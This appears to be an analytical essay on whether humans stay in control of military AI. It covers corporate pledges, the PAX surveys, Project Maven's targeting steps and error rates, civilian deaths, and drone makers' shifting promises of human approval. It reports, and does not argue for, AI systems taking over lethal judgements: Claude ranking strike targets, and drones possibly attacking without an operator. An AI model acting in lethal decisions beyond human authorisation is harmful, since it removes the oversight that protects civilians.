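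The pledge is less clear about a human on the loop. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) quotes its description of weapons that select and engage targets "without human intervention". If a weapon fires because its supervisor did nothing for ten seconds, no human intervened or authorised the shot. On that reading, the pledge rules out more than a promise of human supervision would. A manufacturer might reply that the supervisor could have intervened but chose not to. The pledge created no body to settle such questions or to check what signatories built.

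### Two surveys in 2019

In 2019 PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons, surveyed 50 technology companies and then 50 arms producers. It considered whether each company was developing relevant technology, did relevant military work, and had committed not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. The results appear in PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots* and Slijper's *Slippery Slope* (2019).

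| | Technology companies | Arms producers |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 7 | 4 |
| Medium concern | 22 | 16 |
| High concern | 21 | 30 |
| What earned the top grade | A clear commitment that the company's technology would not go into lethal autonomous weapons | A clear position or policy, given in reply to the survey, on keeping a human in the loop |

The counts do not show that technology companies were more careful, because the top grades required different things. Technology companies also earned the top grade with different kinds of promise. Google earned it with its weapons clause, and said it had carried out more than 100 internal reviews of projects and deals. SoftBank, which then owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics, replied that it had no weapons business. Animal Dynamics, a British company, said its charter barred it from weaponising its products. VisionLabs, which makes image-recognition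 software, said its contracts prohibited military use and that it monitored what its partners built. All four were refusing weapons or military work, so they did not have to decide how much a human should do.

VisionLabs had the strongest arrangement on paper because its contracts also bound the customer. But partners who sell ordinary commercial products are much easier to monitor than an army.

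The companies doing the most relevant work said less than others about autonomous weapons. PAX's *Don't be evil?* reports that Amazon and Microsoft had "so far refused to say no to killer robots". Palantir, Anduril and Clarifai did not reply to repeated requests for their positions. Palantir's silence is a little surprising, because it had been writing for years about the essential role of human judgement. But a company may ignore a campaign group's questionnaire for many reasons, and silence doesn't show that it was building autonomous weapons.

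Slijper had the same difficulty with the arms industry. He began with companies ranked among the 20 largest arms producers on two lists, then added smaller firms active in uncrewed systems, including about a dozen niche suppliers. He sent each company two questions. Eleven responded, and eight of those answered the questions. Northrop Grumman was the only American company to respond. It said it was not developing weapons that attack "without meaningful human control", and that it had no policy specifically on the subject.

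Slijper's survey placed a company in the "high concern" group if it worked on increasingly autonomous weapons and did not give a meaningful reply, so the grade partly reflects willingness to respond. Slijper drew no conclusions about how autonomous any product really was, because much of the technical information was not public. The survey is best read as a record of what companies were willing to put in writing in 2019.

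Unlike the best-graded technology companies, the four best-graded arms producers had every intention of making weapons or vehicles that carry them. Their promises were about human control, and they varied a good deal in strength:

- QinetiQ, a British company, had a policy, approved by its main board, against developing "any system capable of firing a weapon without human intervention".
- Arquus, a French maker of armoured vehicles, said that "under no circumstance" could a weapon open fire autonomously.
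- Leonardo, an Italian company, accepted either a human in the loop or a human on the loop. It therefore left room for weapons that fire unless somebody stops them.
- Milrem, an Estonian maker of uncrewed ground vehicles, said that humans should always control weapons and that its own software only moved the vehicle and avoided obstacles.

Milrem's answer was true of its own products, but other manufacturers mounted the guns and missiles. In September 2019, a team from Raytheon and Lockheed Martin had test-fired anti-tank missiles from a modified version of the vehicle. Milrem said it chose partners who shared its values. A buyer would still have needed a separate promise from whoever supplied the weapon and its targeting software.

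BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, changed its wording within about a year. In 2018 it told a German campaign group that there should always be a "human in the loop" for key decisions, including the use of lethal force. In 2019 it told PAX that it shared its customers' opinion that the use of force required "human input". Slijper points out that "input" suggests a more distant role than control. An officer can give input by setting the boundaries of a search area, without approving any individual shot. BAE had also begun to describe the principle as its customers' view, which partly shifted the promise to them. The change may have been accidental if different employees wrote the two replies, but the later version would better suit a customer who wanted a more autonomous weapon.

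Slijper writes that arms companies treated "autonomous" as a selling point for years, but that many began adding "human in the loop" or "human control" to their product descriptions as public criticism grew. Lockheed Martin called its LRASM anti-ship missile "autonomous" until 2014. The Pentagon maintained that the missile was only semi-autonomous, while Lockheed and the research agency that first developed it would not explain how it chose targets, because the information was classified.

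Lockheed was also testing what one of its managers called "dialable autonomy", using an F-16 as a stand-in for an uncrewed aircraft. The operator was in the loop at both ends of the dial, which ran from full direct control to a setting where the aircraft would work out what to do and how to complete the mission, then ask the operator for clearance.

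## 2018 to 2025: how the human's part in Maven changed

Drew Cukor had hoped Google would build the product he most wanted, a digital map of the battlefield on which an officer could click on a white dot, take its coordinates and aim a weapon at it. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), an interview about her book, Katrina Manson says that after Google left Maven, he rang Palantir and pitched the idea there. Until then, according to Kraus, military users had mostly added Maven's detections to whatever program they already used to watch drone video. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University also worked on a dedicated platform, but Palantir's prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System.

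The clickable dot linked the analyst's work directly to the gunner's. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise that summer in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as the target. Soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Three years earlier Cukor had said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". This was only an exercise, and the soldiers could have rejected the target, but the program was now the one suggesting it.

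### From data feed to damage assessment

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report for a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the platform a decision-support system and leaves out many details because the military was still using it. CSIS later filled in more from Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. Put together with the 2020 exercise, their accounts give roughly this sequence:

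| Step | What people did before | What the software does now | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data feeds | Collected video, reports and printouts from separate systems | Does most of it: puts the feeds on one map | Chooses which algorithms to run on the data |
| 2. Detection | Watched video and searched images | Does it: draws a yellow box around each possible target | Can look outside the boxes, if there is time |
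| 3. Confirming the label | Identified what they had found | Proposes a label | Accepts or rejects the label |
| 4. Nominating a target | Copied the details from one system to another | Carries the details forward | Decides whether to put the target forward |
| 5. Ranking weapons | Matched weapons to targets by hand | Proposes and ranks the options | Picks one |
| 6. Approval | Sought and gave permission by hand | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approves or refuses |
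| 7. Strike | Passed the order to a firing unit | Sends the order | Fires the weapon |
| 8. Assessment | Examined the damage | Shows the live feeds and stores the result | Judges the damage |

The first step saves the most tedious work. Cukor told an interviewer in 2026 that before such tools, staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. That 97 per cent is higher than the 85 per cent Licklider found when he logged his own working day. By 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources through the system.

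Detection is the step that people would find hardest to take back from software. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. People would never have reviewed all of those by hand, so software that flags some of them is a real gain. But an analyst can reject only the software's false detections, such as a box around a farm lorry. She will probably never see a missile launcher or a family that it failed to mark.

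The type of work the analyst does has also changed. Palantir's early software did very little until an analyst asked it a question, but the Maven Smart System first shows her a box and a label, and she responds. People at later steps then rely on her response. If she confirms a tank, a commander can approve a strike on it without opening the image himself, so three people may sign off on a target when only one has looked at the evidence.

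In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares weapons by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The platform can also show where friendly forces and civilians are, but CSIS does not say whether the ranking takes civilians into account. The ranking criteria matter because an officer in a hurry will tend to choose from the top of the list.

Human approval has changed least. Probasco describes software that sends requests to the chain of command, which still has to approve them. The system can also limit what each user sees and does according to role, and these limits are product defaults.

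Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems, "literally moving detections left and right". Palantir had long set out to remove this kind of clerical work. But each transfer also gave someone a reason to look at the target again, and a single system removes that reason unless its designers add a check to replace it.

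Large language models, added later, can summarise thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and suggest courses of action. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs much of Maven's image analysis, told Manson that the language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026) gives her figures as about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Manson also warned there that people were losing the ability to cross-check. By the Iran campaign of 2026, according to Air Force Times, Anthropic's model Claude was ranking targets by importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. In the earlier exercises, soldiers had practised making both judgements themselves.

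### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known measurement of the system comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many in the military regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US history.

Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The report does not explain how anyone scored the two cells, and the comparison is loose. The Iraq cell worked in a real war against an enemy who moved and hid, while the exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Communications and satellites also improved in the twenty years between the two, so the software can't account for the whole difference.

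The comparison also leaves out mistakes, and two cells can handle the same number of targets while one makes many more errors. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by how efficiently the corps could target, but a cell can also be efficient by confirming targets without looking at them.

Some evidence suggests that the soldiers did check the AI's output. They noticed when changing weather made an algorithm worse, and worked with the developers to improve it. At other times they switched algorithms off because accuracy had dropped. One soldier initially concluded that AI for artillery didn't work, and Probasco thinks this suspicion later became justified scepticism. But these users had unusual advantages, because company engineers sat beside them and somebody usually knows where the targets are on a practice range.

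Army leaders hoped to go much faster, with firing units making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared the work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the aim as helping "a commander" process 1,000 decisions an hour. A commander who made them all alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. That may be enough time to dismiss an obvious mistake, but deciding to attack a building should take longer.

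These claims grew as people repeated them. In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, described 1,000 decisions an hour as something Maven could already do, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a group that records civilian harm in war. He also said the team of 20 had outperformed the Iraq cell, whereas Probasco wrote that the team had matched it. The system may have improved in the meantime. But his phrase about "choosing and dismissing targets" is almost identical to Probasco's description of the goal, so he may have been repeating her report.

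### Points of interest for Ukraine

The corps sent people to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and they set up a targeting cell. Manson told Bateman that Maven's algorithms were poor at first because nobody had adapted them to snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite images and pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better versions, sometimes retraining algorithms overnight. They used pictures of the long column of Russian armour heading for Kyiv.

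By May 2022 the corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest". A package often gave a possible target's elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The Americans avoided the word "target" so as not to imply that they were fighting Russia themselves. On some days they passed on 70 points, and the record was 267 in one day.

Over 24 hours, 267 points is one every five and a half minutes, and 70 is about one every 20 minutes. Several analysts sharing the work could have examined each one properly. Making 1,000 decisions an hour all day would produce 24,000, or 90 times the record. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the hourly goal counts dismissed targets and the Ukraine figures count only what the corps passed on. Even so, a check that worked in 2022 might not work at the pace the Army wanted.

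In Ukraine, two armies also shared the human's part. Americans confirmed what the software had found, and Ukrainians decided whether to fire, sometimes only seconds later. A Ukrainian officer who received a location and a time stamp could check the target with his own drone or trust the Americans. The Americans could say that the Ukrainians had made the decision to strike.

The system then spread well beyond the unit that had tested it. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year, $480 million contract to expand access from a limited number of operators to thousands, at five combatant commands and the Joint Staff. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users, according to CSIS, and NATO had bought its own version. Probably few of the new users had an engineer at the next desk who could tell when an algorithm was failing.

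### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

According to Kraus, one officer told Manson that the work could involve agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus argues that this shrinks the gap between AI-assisted and fully automated targeting.

The quotation is only one officer's description, and he seems to have been confirming labels, which happens several steps before anyone orders a strike. Saying yes quickly was also reasonable if the labels were obviously correct.

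But the software was often wrong. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. In unfamiliar terrain, the first models sometimes scored under 10 per cent, according to Manson's book as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

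If "accuracy" means the share of labels that are correct, a thousand labels from the software would include about 400 mistakes, and a thousand from human analysts about 160. An officer who accepted every label from the software would pass on all 400 mistakes, so the military would have done better to have analysts label those objects without it. A careful reviewer might bring the number well below 160, because people and software often make different mistakes. A promise of human review depends on how well the two work together, but the published figures only measure each working alone.

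These figures are also old by AI standards. CSIS writes that the system's performance has "improved dramatically" since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but gives no new accuracy figures. Its claim that the system speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous rests mostly on evidence about productivity.

A reviewer could use the software's confidence score to decide which labels to check, but only if the score is reliable. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program, separate from Maven, was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A reviewer who checked only the labels with low scores would have missed most of the program's errors.

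Manson told Bateman that it isn't enough to say "a human will always make the decision". She wanted to know whether the person had enough time, and whether they would first doubt the machine or themselves. General Chris Donahue, who led the corps during its early work for Ukraine, agreed with her that Maven was a weapons system and added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated."

A general's remark in an interview suggests that at least one senior user saw the human's role as temporary, though it does not bring the software under Directive 3000.09.

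### Intelligence without an analyst

In 2025 the NGA began to take the analyst out of some intelligence products altogether. Whitworth said the agency was using AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated products. "We want to use it for everything, not just targeting," he said. According to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, he announced in September 2025 that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, written with the help of language models.

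This doesn't break a promise that humans will decide whom to attack, because a commander can read a machine-written report and then make up his own mind. But an entirely machine-generated report leaves out the analyst who used to confirm the label at the third step and was often the only person to look at the original image. Marking the report as machine-generated warns the commander about where it came from, but doesn't give him the time or training to do the analyst's work.

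Labelling is still better than leaving readers to guess. It could also help investigators later, if the label stays attached when somebody copies the information into a strike request.

### Does better detection spare civilians?

Kraus thinks Maven's supporters are right that such software can save lives by quickly spotting civilians and warning signs that people miss. Even by the Pentagon's figures, human analysts misidentify about one object in six. One member of the Maven team saw American forces kill their own side by mistake in 2011. He told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot", because it would have recognised patterns that the people there missed. Cukor gave some of the companies a book about the rescue of Yazidi women abducted by Islamic State, and believed better intelligence might have made an American rescue possible.

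Saving time is perhaps an even better argument. If staff really spent 97 per cent of their hours collecting data, software that does it for them could let them study each target for far longer. But their commanders decide whether to use the saved hours to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them. The 18th Airborne Corps' goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests the aim is to strike more.

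Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for evidence of the benefit in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Developers had trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the higher-profile wars. The study, which Airwars carried out with The Intercept, compares alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives its figures:

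| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced harm, and the figures support that conclusion. Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes, but deaths per strike also rose, from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for the other 19.

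The rise in the share of harmful strikes between the two periods could easily be due to chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

Other changes in Somalia at about the same time could each have led to more strikes and more deaths without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", which loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) acknowledges these other causes. According to Bot Mutiny, the article also calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which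 strikes used AI.

Another reason to doubt that Maven caused much of the increase is that the special operators in Somalia had unplugged the software at first, so it can hardly have picked many targets early on. The study is also a poor test of whether good detection software would spare civilians, since the software in Somalia often worked poorly.

The death counts are uncertain. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, which often conflict, so it records a minimum and a maximum. When Airwars began monitoring the war in Somalia, its minimum was 71 civilian deaths since 2007. The new study counts at least 104 in four years, so the totals probably depend a good deal on which alleged strikes the researchers include. Official figures are no more reliable. At the time of that first count, the US command for Africa had admitted two civilian deaths in more than a decade. The Intercept (2019) quotes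 an Amnesty International director who found it "just not plausible" that 110 strikes had killed 800 terrorists and no civilians.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen. Palantir may be right about the current system, but the Somalia figures don't support its claim.

A 2019 raid in Syria shows why better detection may not be enough. American special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat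 lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle that the people watching had not seen. But it could not show the commander who was inside, and if it had missed the vehicle too, the three men might have got home. Better detection protects civilians when it helps somebody recognise them as civilians, but it can endanger them when it only finds more people and vehicles near a battle.

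In a later case, the military could not say whether software had played any part in a strike that killed a civilian. In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped to identify them. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication" of AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Without a record of which strikes began with a software label, nobody can work out how often the people checking those labels approved a wrong one.

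## 2017 to 2026: makers of drones and weapon software

Maven finds targets, but an officer still has to send the order to a separate gun, aircraft or launcher. An attack drone with its own camera, computer and explosives doesn't need that step. If its software can recognise a tank well enough to point it out to an operator, the drone can probably also fly into the tank without the operator's approval. A person approves the attack only because a manufacturer or an army requires it.

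The American companies Anduril and Shield AI and the Turkish company STM sell drones or weapon software, and all three have promised that people will have a role in the decision to attack.

### Anduril arms its software

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus, started Anduril in 2017 with several former Palantir employees. Its first products were for surveillance. Sentry towers sent their pictures to Lattice, a program that detects objects and can run inside towers, cameras or drones. In June 2019, according to FlightGlobal, the US Marine Corps announced plans to buy Anduril's system to guard bases in Japan, Hawaii and Arizona. The towers carried no weapons, so the question of who decided to fire did not arise.

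In October 2019, Anduril announced the Interceptor, a drone that destroys other drones. A human operator "can verify targets and launch Interceptor drones", which then destroy their targets "autonomously" (Anduril, 2019). The word "can" leaves unclear whether the operator has to. New Atlas' *Oculus co-founder steps into anti-drone tech with The Interceptor* described two modes, one in which a person verified the target and one in which Anduril's Lattice software did everything. But according to a Bloomberg profile quoted by Fortune (2019), the Interceptor did not target people and needed "explicit permission from a human operator before each attack". Bloomberg added that somebody could conceivably change those controls later.

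Requiring permission cost Anduril little at this stage. The Interceptor attacked machines, so a mistake would usually destroy somebody's drone and not a person.

In October 2022 Anduril announced armed versions of its Altius drone and advertised their "target recognition". The Verge Today (2022) said it was unclear whether the drones could attack without human oversight or only fly without a pilot, and had asked Anduril to explain. Christian Brose, then the company's chief strategy officer, said the drone was the first weapon Anduril was "talking about developing", but neither the only one in development nor the last.

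Trae Stephens, another Anduril co-founder, gave a clearer answer four months later. The journalist Kara Swisher asked him whether a person at the other end made the decision. "You want a human in the loop on these decisions," he replied, as quoted in New York News Alert's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023). He said mortars scatter shells over farmland and kill civilians, whereas the operator of an Altius drone can see what he is about to hit. Anduril's chief executive said much the same that year about the operator making the final decision.

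The Altius-600M can fly up to 280 miles and circle for as long as four hours before it strikes, according to OODA Loop, and the US government bought hundreds for Ukraine. Over those distances, the promise of human control depends on a working radio or satellite link. If the operator approves the strike at launch, he may be relying on information that will be hours old when the drone arrives.

Anduril's later statements mix up the two kinds of loop. It is developing an uncrewed fighter, the YFQ-44A or Fury, for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, in which drones fly alongside crewed jets. Asked how Fury would avoid shooting at friendly aircraft, Anduril's Jason Levin promised a "human on the loop" so that "the human can make final decisions on which targets to engage" (Aerospace America, *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes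 Next*). A human who makes the final decision on each target is *in* the loop. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), a legal analysis published at the West Point military academy, also calls Fury's design human-on-the-loop, but explains that the AI only proposes actions and does not authorise lethal force.

The "on the loop" label in Anduril's marketing of the Altius could be an innocent slip, since many people in the industry use such terms loosely. But it is also convenient, because it would still be accurate if the company or a customer dropped the approval step.

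In December 2025 Luckey gave a quite different account of why people should decide at all. He told Fox News Sunday that life-and-death decisions were "too morally fraught an area" not to use "the best technology available to you", whatever it was. Thubron, in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*, took this to mean that machines may make the decision. Luckey's words are a little more ambiguous, because an officer can also use AI by asking it for advice. But they rule out a value-based promise to keep humans in charge, because by his reasoning it would be wrong to keep human operators once the software made fewer mistakes.

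Anduril's products have so far stayed closer to Stephens's answer than to Luckey's reasoning. The pressure to loosen human control is greatest in shooting down drones, which was the Interceptor's role. The US Army has chosen Lattice to direct its defences against small drones, and NextGenDefense reports that one operator can engage several threats at once with this approach. A critic in the Columbus Free Press objects that Anduril sells the system as faster than human decision-making. In 2019 the operator gave permission before each attack, but if a dozen drones arrived together, he would more likely give it once for the whole group.

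### When only a setting requires approval

The Pentagon counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security interprets the definitions as depending on whether a weapon is both able and authorised to choose its own targets. The same drone can therefore be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on what its user allows, and some weapons that could act on their own are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

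A demonstration that Anduril staged for journalists in West Texas in September 2024 shows how small the difference can be. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a single technician controlling four small jet drones with voice and keyboard commands:

1. Before the flight, a mission planner draws the area that the drones will patrol and picks from a set of ready-made formations and behaviours.
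2. The planner can also require the drones to ask for permission before they engage.
3. The drones take off and patrol. When a simulated enemy approaches, the software asks whether it may intercept, and the technician authorises it.
4. The enemy enters a forbidden zone. The software asks whether it may engage, and the technician tells one drone to do so.
5. That drone fires a simulated missile.

The human is in the loop because the planner chose this in the second step. Without that choice, the drones would presumably fly the same patrol, detect the same aircraft and fire the same missile, only sooner. The journalists, whose travel Anduril had paid for, could not tell how much of the demonstration the company had programmed in advance. Anduril had not yet tested the software much against jammed radios or confusing targets.

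A requirement for human approval can sit in several places, and different people can remove it:

| What stops the weapon acting alone | Example | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the ability | Early versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, which people mostly piloted by hand and which could chase a chosen target by itself only in the final dive | The manufacturer, by adding software or sensors |
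| A mission setting | The drones in Anduril's demonstration | The customer's mission planner, before any flight |
| Design together with operating procedure | The Altius | The manufacturer and the customer between them |
| National policy | Weapons that armed forces could field as autonomous but choose not to | The government |

A promise to keep humans in charge is safest when the weapon lacks the ability to attack without human approval, but manufacturers are adding that ability. If approval is a mission setting, the seller can truthfully say that its drone asks for permission, even though the customer can turn the request off. The customer then decides whether the promise is kept, whether or not anyone has announced the change.

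A seller could keep more control by building a drone that cannot arm its warhead without a coded approval from an operator. Few armies would want one, because an enemy could keep the warhead from arming by jamming the approval signal.

Frequent updates also make it hard to know which version a promise covers. Richard Drake, who ran Anduril's British business, told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2024) that companies like his "drop a software update every two weeks". At that rate, a weapon in service for ten years would go through about 260 versions.

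The software that flies a drone may come from a different company than the aircraft. The Lieber Institute reports that in February 2026 an Anduril Fury switched in flight between Anduril's Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind and completed the same test points under each. *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes an Air Force official who was pleased that the service could "make changes very quickly". Switching software should also help the Air Force avoid depending on one supplier. But while Anduril can promise how Lattice will treat a request to fire, it can't promise how its aircraft will behave when another company's software is flying it.

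Even with approval switched on, the operator may not choose each target. US policy lets the operator select a group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon has not explained whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the group. If so, the drones would be choosing their own targets after the selected formation had broken up, but the weapon would arguably still count as semi-autonomous.

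The customer can also affect whether these promises last. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the US Defense Department wants a new drone warfare headquarters to begin operating by October 2027 and to build up uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. The department is also rewriting its policy on autonomous weapons. If a company's drones need human approval only because Pentagon policy requires it, the company's promise could lapse when the policy changes, even if its software stays the same.

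### Shield AI moves the decision to the launch

Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, founded Shield AI in 2015 with his brother Ryan and a third partner. He told S&P Global that he had thought about what the military of 2035 would look like and decided that AI should be "piloting and commanding every military asset". He has since postponed the date to between 2040 and 2045. The company's main product, Hivemind, is an "AI pilot" that flies drones and jets without GPS, a radio link or a remote pilot.

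In July 2023 its general counsel, Jim Carlson, a former Marine attack helicopter pilot, set out the company's position in *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War* (Carlson, 2023). He wrote that the company was focused on resisting jamming, "not on automating lethality", and that its work aimed mainly to let uncrewed aircraft carry out reconnaissance. He did not promise that the company would stay out of weapons work. He called the weaponisation of autonomous systems inevitable, and he thought people could use such weapons lawfully as long as they understood what the weapons could do, how to constrain them and how they might fail.

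Three years later Shield AI was putting its software into weapons on a large scale. Newdick (2026), in *U.S. Military's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*, reports that the company had been shipping hundreds of AI pilots to Ukraine for one-way attack drones. The Pentagon had also chosen Hivemind for LUCAS, a $35,000 attack drone that American forces first used in combat against Iran in 2026. A single operator was meant to direct a swarm of them, and a demonstration was planned for the autumn.

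In Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, a 2026 podcast interview, Tseng still called the decision to kill "100% a human decision" and said that this was the policy of his company, the US military and NATO. He based this partly on his own experience of making that decision in combat. His personal view sounds like a value-based promise, but US policy does not require a human to make every decision to kill.

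In an earlier statement to a US Senate forum, Tseng gave a more practical reason. He quoted the Pentagon's rule on human judgment and said that any company selling to the department was expected to comply, and that Shield AI saw no other option. This ties the company's practice to its customer's rule, so if the Pentagon loosened the rule, Shield AI would have an option it says it does not have now.

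Tseng made a similar qualification in the podcast interview. He compared autonomy to an on-off switch and said that the systems would not decide to use lethal force "if humans have not allowed them to do so". Turning the switch on is a human decision, but that decision may cover every target the drone finds while it is on.

Tseng seems to mean a decision made before or at launch. He told Newdick that the moral decision to use lethal force "is always made by a human", and compared what follows to firing a cruise missile, with the AI helping to carry out a person's decision to launch. The comparison works well for a fixed target. An officer who fires a missile at a fuel depot knows what he has chosen to destroy, and better navigation makes the missile more likely to hit the depot rather than the houses beside it.

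It works less well for a drone that can change its plan. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* describes tests in Spain with the Hornet, a drone made by the European company Destinus. During one flight, a second drone sent the Hornet a new target location, and Hivemind planned a new low-level route to it, avoiding threats that appeared on the way. The operator still decided whether to attack, and in the last phase of the tests he ordered the final dive onto a target he had designated. Shield AI calls this human-on-the-loop authority, but its description again fits a human in the loop.

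Those tests had working radios. In Ukraine, according to the same case study, Hivemind is piloting attack drones without GPS or communications. An operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot approve its final dive or call it off, so he has to make any decision earlier, perhaps by marking a target on a screen before the signal is lost. Defence Industry Europe gives the company's description of a system that can "sense, decide and act independently" within limits the operator has set, which is much looser than requiring a human decision about each strike.

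Shield AI often cannot find out what its customers do with those limits. Tseng said partners can choose not to share what happens on a mission, and that about two-thirds of the company's revenue the previous year came from outside the United States. When Newdick asked about fielding the new LUCAS drones, Tseng replied that it was "up to the government".

The company also has a strong commercial reason to offer drones that need no link. Tseng said a typical attack drone for Ukraine costs about $8,000, including $1,000 for the AI pilot, and that the share hitting their targets had risen from one in ten to ten in ten. A month later, his brother Ryan gave a more cautious figure in *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (Trimble, 2026). He said the best "autonomous weapons" succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time, while jamming had pushed GPS-guided munitions below 5 per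 cent.

Even on the lower figure, the saving is large. A $7,000 drone that hits one time in ten costs $70,000 per hit, while an $8,000 drone that hits three times in four costs about $10,700. These are the seller's numbers, and a hit means only that the drone struck what it was aiming at, whether or not the target was correctly identified. But an army with a limited budget will still have a strong reason to buy the more accurate drone.

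Shield AI has kept its promise if the promise means that a person authorises the use of force at some point. But that person's role has narrowed. In 2023 the company's software mostly flew cameras, and in 2026 it steers explosives to places where nobody can call them back. Carlson's statement about not automating lethality described the company's focus at the time but no longer describes much of what Shield AI sells.

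### STM and the strikes in Libya

STM makes the Kargu-2, a small drone that explodes on its target. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Libyan government forces had used it during the civil war against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and drone. Just Security notes that some analysts concluded the Kargu had acted as a fully autonomous weapon, and that STM disputed this.

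STM states that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes in full. This wording is firmer than Anduril's or Shield AI's because it rules out a person who only supervises.

The wording does not establish whether an operator picked each target in Libya before the connection ended or the drone picked the targets itself. STM's statement also describes how customers ought to use the Kargu, but a customer in a remote war zone can use it differently without STM's permission.

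Just Security warns that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Anduril and Shield AI promote autonomy to generals while telling everyone else that humans stay in control.

### Jamming, speed and the critics' reply

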